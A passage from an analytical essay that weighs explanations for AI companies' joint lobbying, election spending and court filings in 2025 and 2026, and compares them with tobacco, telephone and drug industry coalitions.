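The three explanations for joint lobbying predict different patterns of signatures. If AI companies mainly want weaker rules, nearly all of them should oppose any binding law. Some might stay out of the lobbying to save money, since they would benefit from it anyway, but none should pay to support such a law.

If the companies want to shut out competitors, we would expect them to split by market position. The makers of the best closed models would back strict rules, and companies that are behind or that give their models away would oppose them.

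The safety explanation is harder to test, because almost any company will sign something if it loses nothing by doing so. It predicts that at least some companies will take a position that loses them money or goodwill and stick to it.

### Seven companies and five joint efforts

The table shows where seven American frontier AI companies stood on five joint efforts. The moratorium, which the trade association INCOMPAS lobbied for, is the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. SpaceX's row includes the earlier choices of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A dash means a company's position on the moratorium is unclear.

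| | Frontier Model Forum | AI Infrastructure Coalition | State-law moratorium (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) | Open-weights letter (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Member | No | Through INCOMPAS | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Member | No | Opposed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Google | Member | Member | Supported | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Member | Member | Supported | Refused | Signed |
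| Microsoft | Member | Member | Through INCOMPAS | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Member | No | – | Signed | Signed |
| SpaceX | No | No | – | Safety chapter only | Signed |

No two companies made the same five choices. They came closest to a united front for weaker rules on the moratorium, which two companies backed by name and two more helped fund an association that supported. But Anthropic publicly opposed it, whereas a free rider would have stayed quiet and benefited from the others' lobbying.

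The EU code only partly fits the exclusion view. Meta, whose models had fallen behind the leaders' by then, refused to sign, but Amazon signed even though its models were no stronger than Meta's.

Google joined all five efforts. It belongs to a forum that studies the dangers of frontier models, but also supported a moratorium that would have blocked state laws about those dangers. A company with so many businesses may join efforts mostly to have a say in them, so Google's memberships are weak evidence of its aims. Refusals are more informative, and the most conspicuous is Anthropic's absence from the open-weights letter.

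### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models, press reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups responded with an open letter on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page. The original signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz.

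The signers argued that open models let startups and universities build on advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers who run their own copy can't get locked in to one supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders against cyberattacks needed models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure". They asked the government to widen access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

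Most of the original signers had an obvious commercial reason to want this. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, so it gains when more models are in use. Microsoft rents out computing power, Hugging Face hosts open models, and Meta had built its AI strategy around giving models away. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), how a company makes money can help predict its position.

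The exclusion view fit the list of signatories for only about two days after the launch. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three biggest missing names were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leaders in closed models, which would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI then signed over the weekend, and Amazon and SpaceX also joined. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories.

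Google and OpenAI gave up very little by signing. Both publish some smaller open-weight models, and the letter opposes banning open models but doesn't rule out tests for the most capable ones. Google could therefore sign less than two weeks after Hassabis proposed compulsory testing that would cover open models. The two positions are still slightly awkward together, because the letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while a test before release is meant to find dangers that haven't harmed anyone yet.

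The letter also left open where legitimate distillation ends, which is partly why it could attract 270 signatures. The signers defended distillation as a widely used technique, but said that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raised legitimate concerns. OpenAI and Google could accept that wording and keep working together to catch Chinese developers who copied their models.

This makes the late signatures weak evidence of what either company wants. It seems more likely that OpenAI signed because it didn't want to be one of the few holdouts than because it changed its mind about open models over a weekend.

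### Why Anthropic refused

In an Anthropic statement on 27 July, Amodei agreed that open models widen access and give customers more control, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he didn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In his main example, a very capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

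He also rejected the ban that had prompted the letter. He thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because those businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. He instead wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). They have a point about Amodei's alternatives to a ban, each of which could help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and the safety tests may be harder for open models to pass. But Amodei said a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, so a company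 that only wanted protection would have had good reason to stay quiet about it.

OpenAI and Google also depend on selling access to closed models, and they signed, so the business model can't be the whole reason Anthropic didn't. Its executives may be more worried about misuse. They may also value the company's reputation for caution, which helps it attract some customers and researchers.

Refusing did Anthropic some harm. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that the company's idiosyncrasies had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners as it prepared to go public. But business customers were still paying premium prices for its models, so it could withstand the strain. The refusal fits the safety explanation better than OpenAI's late signature does, though it wasn't a large sacrifice.

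### Chip exports

Export controls divide Anthropic from Nvidia more sharply than open weights do. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and Anthropic all disclosed lobbying on export controls in the first quarter of 2026. Someone who read only those disclosures might think the companies were allies.

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on chip smuggling. He reasons that building the strongest models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and that China can make only a limited number itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that export controls push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and that America is better off if the world builds on American chips.

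Nvidia's and Anthropic's positions on chip controls match their finances. Nvidia loses sales when the government closes a market, while Anthropic loses nothing and gets weaker Chinese competitors. Anthropic's support for the controls fits the theory of raising rivals' costs very well. It also fits a sincere fear of authoritarian governments with powerful AI, so we can't tell from it which motive matters more.

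The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, split the industry in a similar way. It would have required chipmakers to offer their scarce advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy chips in huge quantities, supported it, and Nvidia opposed it. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The dispute was between chip suppliers and their customers, and had little to do with which companies led in AI.

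### The money in the 2026 elections

The industry divided into opposing camps in its election spending, which costs much more than adding a signature. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman were also among its biggest donors. They gave as individuals, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane talked with Andreessen Horowitz before the launch and advised Greg Brockman on his political spending.

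Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption of state AI laws. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. By the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million in total (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

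*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its donation on elections. The restriction matters less than it appears to, because Anthropic's money can cover the group's policy work and overheads, which frees other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also gave the network $1 million himself.

Both networks spent money on people who had written AI legislation. Public First spent $3.5 million supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Leading the Future spent $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the federal preemption proposal. The networks occasionally supported the same candidate, so their spending doesn't always indicate a clear disagreement about policy. For example, Leading the Future spent $473,000 on the Republican Kevin Hern, and Public First spent $808,000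 on him.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Estimates of the combined total range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Fortune, 2026).

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had beaten Bores, its main target, but had not gained an ally. Public First spent more than Leading the Future but failed to get Bores elected.

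This race also makes OpenAI's position harder to interpret. Its president's money helped defeat an author of the RAISE Act, but OpenAI has since backed the law. Either the company and its president wanted different things, or OpenAI's view of state laws changed after its president had already committed much of the money.

### The November results

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers.

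The largest AI-funded effort in a competitive general election backed Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, by Stan's figures. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million.

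Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary supporting Rhett Marques, who lost in November. In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either camp lost. Democrats did well nationally, so many of these candidates might have lost whatever the AI groups did. However, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centers helped the Democrats, which would make the industry's money a liability for some of the candidates who received it.

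Raw win rates don't help much in judging the networks. Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that reported backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. That money may earn some gratitude from the winners, but it can't have changed many results. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

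### Meta's separate campaign

Meta funded its own groups instead of joining either network. It committed $65 million to state elections through four super PACs, two of them new, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. One of the new groups supports Republicans and the other Democrats.

Texas was one of the first targets. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed group spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries there, including races for the legislature. Meta has data centers in Texas, where officials have argued over whether to regulate them. Spending separately from other donors makes sense for Meta, which has particular needs in particular states, because it can choose every candidate without having to persuade them.

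The technology industry did better in California than in Congress. Its companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races and helped elect nine business-backed Democrats, according to *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026). That total includes many donors besides Meta, so it doesn't show how well the candidates Meta backed did. Analysts told KQED, in *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*, that most of the victories came in safe Democratic districts. But two Democrats can face each other in a California general election, so money can still decide which kind of Democrat wins there.

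The election money is the clearest evidence that AI companies are not running a single campaign for weaker rules. Leading the Future fits the description of such a campaign, and Meta's groups probably do too, but Anthropic funded a group on the other side. The rules at issue would apply to Anthropic immediately, which weakens the possible objection that it funded the group to get rules that would burden its rivals.

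### Court filings

Rival AI companies have a reason to support each other in court, because a ruling against one can become a precedent for the rest. They have agreed most on copyright. In August 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Consumer Technology Association filed a joint amicus brief supporting Anthropic, which wanted to appeal a decision that let authors sue it as a class for downloading pirated books. CCIA's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which all compete with Anthropic. Anthropic settled the case soon afterwards for $1.5 billion.

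Anthropic's competitors gained little from the copyright lawsuit against it, since every large developer has trained models on copyrighted work and several faced similar lawsuits. A shared interest in weaker rules explains the companies' cooperation well here, because they all wanted to limit the same liability and none could expect to escape it if the others lost.

The Pentagon dispute was different because a rival could take the business Anthropic lost. In February 2026, the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic after a fight over whether the department could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon around the same time. When Anthropic sued in March, Microsoft filed an amicus brief supporting it. Microsoft competes with Anthropic, but it also sells Claude to its customers and is a large military supplier, so it had reasons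 to worry about the immediate disruption and the precedent.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed another brief supporting Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, and their employers did not sign. Because the employees had no commercial reason to help a competitor keep its government contracts, their brief is good evidence that many researchers share Anthropic's concerns about military AI. It does not show whether OpenAI or Google would turn down the same work.

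### Companies and their employees

The July letters are also easy to confuse. Willison (2026) explains in *Open letters about AI development* that companies signed the open-weights letter, while employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* four days later. But Axios wrote that Anthropic had "joined" the employees' petition.

Google and Meta signed the letter against restricting open models, while some of their employees signed the statement asking for tools to slow AI down. A person could reasonably agree with both. But treating the employees' signatures as evidence of their company's position would make Meta look much more interested in slowing AI down than anything it has done suggests.

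Employees can still influence a company, especially when they are hard to replace. If hundreds of researchers publicly ask for a way to slow down, executives who oppose the idea risk losing some of them to a competitor. That could help explain why OpenAI endorsed its employees' statement.

### Whether larger coalitions win

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a study of American lobbying by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, suggests that money and numbers matter less than people assume. The researchers chose 98 federal issues by asking a random sample of lobbyists what they were working on, then interviewed more than 300 people and followed the issues for four years. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a side, whether or not those people worked together.

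Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues, and the side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. The money may still have mattered, because wealthy groups often appeared on both sides and partly cancelled each other out, and existing policy may already have reflected earlier victories by the rich.

The advantage of the status quo makes it easier for AI companies to block a federal safety law than to win preemption. To block a law, they only have to stop Congress from acting. Preemption requires Congress to pass something, and the companies that want it have so far failed to get it. A coalition with the same members and budget could therefore look weak when it asks for preemption and strong when it opposes regulation.

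Agreement also seems to help. David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee (2012) surveyed people who had lobbied on federal agencies' rules and analyzed how the rules changed. They found that coalitions had more influence when they were larger and when the groups lobbying agreed with each other. It is harder for an agency to dismiss a request if nobody with relevant knowledge is arguing against it. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium hurt the moratorium's supporters for much the same reason, because senators could point to a leading AI company that didn't want it.

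Wiebke Marie Junk (2019) studied lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. She found that coalitions uniting different parts of society, such as businesses and citizens' groups, were more likely to succeed on issues that got a lot of public attention, but that this diversity was a disadvantage on obscure issues. Groups with different aims take effort to hold together, and politicians may not care about broad support when few people are watching.

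By Junk's standard, the open-weights letter is large but not especially diverse. Some signatories are non-profits, such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but most are technology companies and investors. The AI Infrastructure Coalition brings together two kinds of business, technology and energy companies. Neither resembles an alliance that also includes unions or consumer groups. Such an alliance should help most on prominent issues, and AI has become one.

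### What companies and associations tell agencies

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined the evidence that coalitions give government. The researchers collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals or requests for information about AI. After removing very short comments, form letters and unreadable files, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

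The table gives the number of citations that their statistical model predicts for a comment of typical length.

| Who sent the comment | Predicted citations |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Businesses cited less evidence in these comments than every group except individuals. This offers little support for the fear that industry captures regulators by flooding them with technical information. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of individual businesses and government documents at 2.3 times the rate, but did not cite significantly more research. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour, in which companies rely on informal sources and their associations handle the law. It makes sense for companies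 to share the cost of legal work that would be much the same for all of them.

The study has two important limits as evidence about AI companies. Its business category includes any company that commented, so it doesn't isolate the frontier developers. It also counts citations without measuring whether they persuaded anyone. A company that already has direct access to officials may not need many citations, and the researchers acknowledge that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

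Earlier research is mixed on whether comments influence agencies. Yackee and her colleagues found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules. But Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests, probably to make the rule easier to defend in court.

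## What the tobacco companies' joint bodies did

American cigarette companies paid jointly for research and public relations for more than forty years, and lawsuits later forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents. Researchers can therefore compare what the companies told the public with what their executives told each other. Outsiders studying AI companies mostly have only the public statements.

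Jeffrey Harris, an economist and physician at MIT, studied these documents as an expert witness for the US government, which paid him $400 an hour. In his *Written Direct Testimony*, he concluded that the companies had colluded on health instead of competing. His interpretations present one side's case, but he quotes the companies' own documents.

### The 1953 meeting and the Frank Statement

In the early 1950s, cigarette makers competed on health claims. Lorillard advertised that its Kent brand removed seven times more tar and nicotine than any other, and Viceroy's maker advertised "Double-Barreled Health Protection". Harris thinks these claims may have put some people off smoking, presumably by reminding them that cigarettes could be dangerous.

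Evidence linking smoking to cancer was also growing. Four studies in 1950 found high rates of smoking among lung cancer patients. In December 1953, researchers reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice had given nearly half of them skin cancer. Cigarette sales fell about 2 percent that year, the first drop since the Great Depression.

On 15 December, the heads of all the major cigarette companies except Liggett & Myers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. With help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

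On 4 January 1954, the committee's members published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a large advertisement in 448 newspapers. They wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and questioned the statistics linking the two. They promised to pay jointly for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". In the text PBS reproduces, they said a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would run the research, with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry.

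Doubt about the link between smoking and disease was easier to defend in 1954 than later. The federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that scientists had not reached a consensus before the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies recognised the link in internal documents while publicly denying it.

### How the companies kept doubt alive

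The companies divided the work between two bodies. The research committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, gave out grants. The Tobacco Institute, which they founded in 1958, handled lobbying and publicity.

The council mainly paid for research on diseases such as cancer, and much less for research on tobacco. In January 1968, Addison Yeaman, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, recorded how another industry lawyer, Janet Brown, had defended this policy at a lunch. She said it let the companies keep arguing that the evidence against smoking was too weak to justify studying tobacco more closely, and that scientists should first learn more about the disease.

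The policy could work even if the research was good. A scientist might use a grant to study how a lung cell becomes cancerous, and publish honest results that revealed little about cigarettes. The companies could still cite the grant as evidence that whether smoking caused cancer was an open question.

Lawyers directed some of the research. Kessler's findings cover "special projects" at the council, special accounts that lawyers used, and work to develop expert witnesses. A lawyer could fund a scientist whose theory might help the companies, then call that scientist to testify. The European Environment Agency says that lawyers and executives, instead of scientists, controlled the design of industry research and how it reached the public. Involving lawyers also let the companies argue that unfavourable results were confidential legal material.

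The companies had a strong reason to share a legal defence, because if one of them admitted that smoking caused cancer, smokers could use the admission in lawsuits against all of them. The Minnesota District Court's *Report of Special Master*, from a lawsuit the state filed in 1994, traced the joint defence back to 1954. Kessler called the lawyers' conduct a "sad and disquieting chapter" in the history of their profession, according to Discover's *Seven Days to Go*.

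The Tobacco Institute spread doubt among the public. In a 1972 memo, one of its executives, Fred Panzer, described creating doubt as the industry's strategy. He proposed a campaign to suggest other causes of smokers' illnesses, such as heredity, stress and air pollution, according to SourceWatch.

Free riding on this campaign was probably easy to spot, because six companies shipped more than 98 percent of the cigarettes sold in the United States.

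### The agreement not to compete on safety

A company that developed a less harmful cigarette could have taken customers from all its rivals. Harris uses a simple model to explain why the companies might have agreed not to develop one. They save money by all selling the same inferior product, but each is tempted to win customers with a better one. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that a price cartel faces, except that the companies hold down quality instead of output.

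Several industry documents refer to a "gentleman's agreement" that no company would do biological research on smoking in its own laboratories. SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement* reports that William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, described such an agreement in a 2002 deposition.

The best evidence that the companies enforced their agreement not to do biological research comes from 1970. Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's head of research, told a scientist at British American Tobacco (BAT) what had happened when he asked his superiors for permission to do such research. They said the heads of the companies had agreed not to. Wakeham replied that R.J. Reynolds and two other companies were already doing it. Philip Morris's chief executive phoned the president of Reynolds, who denied it. Wakeham then claimed to have floor plans of the Reynolds laboratory. Reynolds's president checked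 and found that Wakeham was largely right. Reynolds closed its biology section, and the head of biology resigned.

Harris confirmed from other documents that Reynolds abruptly stopped its animal research that spring. He found no clear evidence that it did so because the work was too expensive or had failed. This looks very much like a cartel catching a member that broke its agreement, though the account of the phone call is second-hand. The agreement was weakening by then, because Philip Morris had reluctantly let Wakeham start his own research.

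Another rule reduced the reward for making cigarettes safer. In 1981, the Reynolds scientist Frank Colby wrote that the American manufacturers had a "clear-cut agreement" to share, free of charge, any discovery that might help them in the smoking and health controversy. He concluded that Reynolds had no incentive to fund a university proposal for removing harmful chemicals from smoke. Customers benefit when companies share existing safety discoveries, but a company that must give away every discovery has less reason to look for one.

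The companies also avoided making health claims against each other. In 1977, an employee of United States Tobacco told the New York Post that smokeless tobacco seemed to be the least dangerous kind. The company's general counsel apologized to the cigarette companies and told them the employee no longer worked there.

That June, executives of several international tobacco companies met secretly at Shockerwick House in England to agree on a limit to what they would voluntarily concede about smoking and health. Governments that wanted more would have to pass laws. The chairman of Imperial Tobacco had warned that without an agreement, companies and countries might be "picked off one by one".

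Harris found no written contract for any of these agreements, and did not expect to. But documents from Philip Morris, BAT and Reynolds, written between 1968 and 1983, all mention an agreement about research. Their accounts differ on how well the companies kept to it. By 1983, Colby and a colleague knew of at least two companies that had broken the ban on animal research, and they doubted that anyone would still share a discovery.

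Fear of lawsuits might have kept safer cigarettes off the market even without an agreement. Liggett, which Wakeham said had never been party to the research ban, developed a promising product called Project XA. It treated tobacco with palladium to reduce some of the carcinogens in smoke. In tests on mice, the tar was 78 to 100 percent less carcinogenic, although the researchers worried that another ingredient might add different carcinogens. Liggett never sold it. Marketing XA as safer would have meant saying that Liggett's existing brands were more dangerous, which would have helped smokers suing over them.

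### What the court decided

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under the federal racketeering law. After a trial without a jury, Judge Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. She found that for decades they had falsely denied and minimised the harms of smoking.

The court ruled on fraud, not on whether the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing not to compete on safety. Harris told the court that he had not done an antitrust analysis. Before the trial, Kessler refused to dismiss the claim that the companies had suppressed less hazardous cigarettes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. That decision allowed the claim to go to trial but did not settle whether it was true.

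Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, said the 2006 ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence", the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. In 2009, the appeals court upheld the finding of liability against the companies but not against the research council or the Tobacco Institute, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*.

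The penalties were small for fifty years of fraud. An earlier appeals ruling had stopped the government from claiming the companies' past profits. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrective statements and stop using words such as "light" and "low tar".

### What broke the alliance

In April 1994, the chief executives of the major tobacco companies told Congress they did not believe smoking was addictive. Later that year, someone leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher in California. The first studies of those documents, published in 1995, made the companies' denials much harder to sustain while states were suing them for the cost of treating smokers.

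Liggett was the first company to defect, settling with five states in 1996 and 22 in 1997. In the second settlement, it admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and agreed to hand over documents about the industry's joint defence. The other companies could no longer rely on every company saying the same thing in court.

Liggett had only about 2.4 percent of the market, so it gained much less than its rivals from the industry's joint denials, but losing one large lawsuit could have ruined it. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* explains that Kessler later exempted Liggett from her penalties because it had left the conspiracy and helped officials.

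In November 1998, the four largest companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's documents. The settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. It also banned the companies from agreeing with each other to suppress health research or the development of new products. This ban addressed the gentleman's agreement more directly than anything in Kessler's order.

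### Why Philip Morris wanted regulation

In June 2009, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to regulate tobacco. *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* explains that the agency could now set standards for what cigarettes contain, though it could not eliminate nicotine. It could also make companies disclose their ingredients and research. Philip Morris backed the law, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's main brand. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it.

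The nickname reflects the theory of raising rivals' costs. A company with half the market has less to fear from advertising limits than a competitor trying to win its customers. The law also required FDA permission for new products but let existing ones stay on sale. A shared cost need not hurt the companies that pay it. When Congress raised the cigarette tax by 8 cents a pack in 1983, manufacturers raised their wholesale prices by 16 cents. Harris argues that the tax helped them coordinate the increase without talking to each other.

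Philip Morris had other reasons. By 1999 it was preparing for regulation, even while the industry fought the FDA in court, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. In an internal presentation that year, the company called harm reduction a critical regulatory issue and said working with regulators would be desirable. An FDA endorsement might have solved the old problem of selling a safer cigarette, since customers would not have had to take the company's word that it was safer.

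Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argued that the law also helped the industry repair its image, because companies could now describe their products as regulated by the FDA. They objected to giving companies that had broken the racketeering law representatives on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Sharon Eubanks had led the government's legal team in the racketeering case. But the tobacco law did weaken the industry in some ways, such as by giving states and cities more power over tobacco advertising, and many health groups supported it.

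Market shares do not show that Philip Morris gained much. It sold about half of American cigarettes both before the law and five years after it. Lorillard, which had opposed the law, increased its share, helped by its menthol brand Newport. Congress had exempted menthol when it banned other flavours. Philip Morris might have lost customers without the law, so it may still have benefited, but the law did not drive out its competitors. The biggest new threat came from e-cigarettes, which the FDA did not start regulating until 2016. In 2018, Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of the leading brand, Juul.

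### How closely AI companies resemble them

The table compares the tobacco companies before their alliance broke with the leading AI companies today.

| | Tobacco companies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements about danger | Jointly denied it | Several chief executives warn of catastrophe |
| Damaging findings about their own products | Hid them | Publish many, withhold some details |
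| Jointly funded research | Mainly on disease, not cigarettes | Includes tests of AI models |
| Competition on safety | Agreed to limit it | Some companies advertise their safety work |
| Voluntary promises | Used them to head off laws | Offered them in place of state laws, though several companies now ask for binding rules |

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) argues that large technology companies use research funding much as tobacco companies did. It compares the tobacco research committee to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. It argues that such efforts will probably do some good, as some tobacco-funded research did, but that the profit motive is likely to limit them. Funding researchers also gives executives something to cite when they face scrutiny. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, referred to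 "independent academics" when he spoke to Congress.

The tobacco committee was harmful partly because the industry funded it, but also because the companies steered it away from studying cigarettes and let lawyers choose some of the projects. The comparison with AI therefore depends a lot on who picks the research questions. The Frontier Model Forum's publications deal with the dangers of the models themselves, which is closer to what the Frank Statement promised than to what the tobacco companies did.

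The parallel is stronger for voluntary promises. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company. The document shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work, but promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments. OpenAI's 2025 offer to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws looks similar. But the tobacco companies' conduct was cynical because they knew the agreements did not work, and the offer does not show that OpenAI expected its cooperation to fail. AI companies' record of keeping their promises is better evidence on that point.

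The best reason to take the comparison seriously is how long the tobacco companies' deception lasted. In January 1954, a group of competing companies promised in the newspapers to pay for independent research, and readers had little reason to doubt them. It took forty years, a leak and a defector to reveal what the companies were doing. An AI company's public statements could look as responsible as that promise did.

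The first argument against the comparison is that tobacco companies denied a danger they recognised in their own documents, while Amodei and Altman have told the public that their products could become catastrophic. Tabarrok's argument that regulatory capture doesn't explain a request for a pause applies here too, and even Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere.

However, warning about a future catastrophe is much less risky for a company than admitting a present harm. A tobacco executive who said that cigarettes caused cancer would have helped thousands of smokers sue. An AI executive who says that a future model might be dangerous admits no liability for the current one, and may even make the product sound more impressive. A fairer test is what AI companies say about harm their products have already done. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic let METR publish an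 assessment of its research, though with heavy redactions. Both were far more open than the tobacco companies, but AI companies still decide what the public sees.

AI companies' agreements also have a different purpose, at least so far. The gentleman's agreement discouraged tobacco companies from doing more to make cigarettes safer, while a pacing agreement would require AI companies to meet an agreed safety minimum. A pacing agreement could still come to resemble the tobacco agreement if companies treated the minimum as enough or stopped pointing out the faults in each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the problems they found, which is roughly the opposite of what Philip Morris and Reynolds agreed to do. Any joint safety agreement should leave companies free to keep doing this and to advertise a safer model as safer.

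## How telephone, cable and drug companies lobbied together

The tobacco companies stayed united because an admission by one could hurt all of them in court. American telephone companies faced no such common threat in the mid-1990s, and they spent millions of dollars lobbying against each other. Twenty years later, many of the same companies joined their cable rivals in a campaign against rules for internet service. Drug companies have mostly stayed united, but they accept a powerful regulator, pay for much of its work, and bargain with the government over the terms.

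### Local against long-distance carriers

AT&T gave up its local telephone business in 1984 to settle an antitrust case. Seven regional companies, the Baby Bells, took it over. They had near-monopolies on local calls but could not sell long-distance service, a market where AT&T competed with MCI and Sprint. Congress wrote the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to open both markets to more competition. According to Crandall's *Are We Deregulating Telephone Services?* (1997), Congress apparently wanted long-distance and cable companies to sell local service and the Baby Bells to sell long distance.

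The Bells and the long-distance companies fought over which market would open first. If the Bells could sell long distance immediately, they could offer customers both local and long-distance service while still controlling the only telephone wire into most homes. The long-distance companies therefore wanted the Bells to meet a long list of requirements before they could enter, while the Bells wanted a short one. Each side asked Congress for rules that would burden the other and could reasonably say that its version would help customers.

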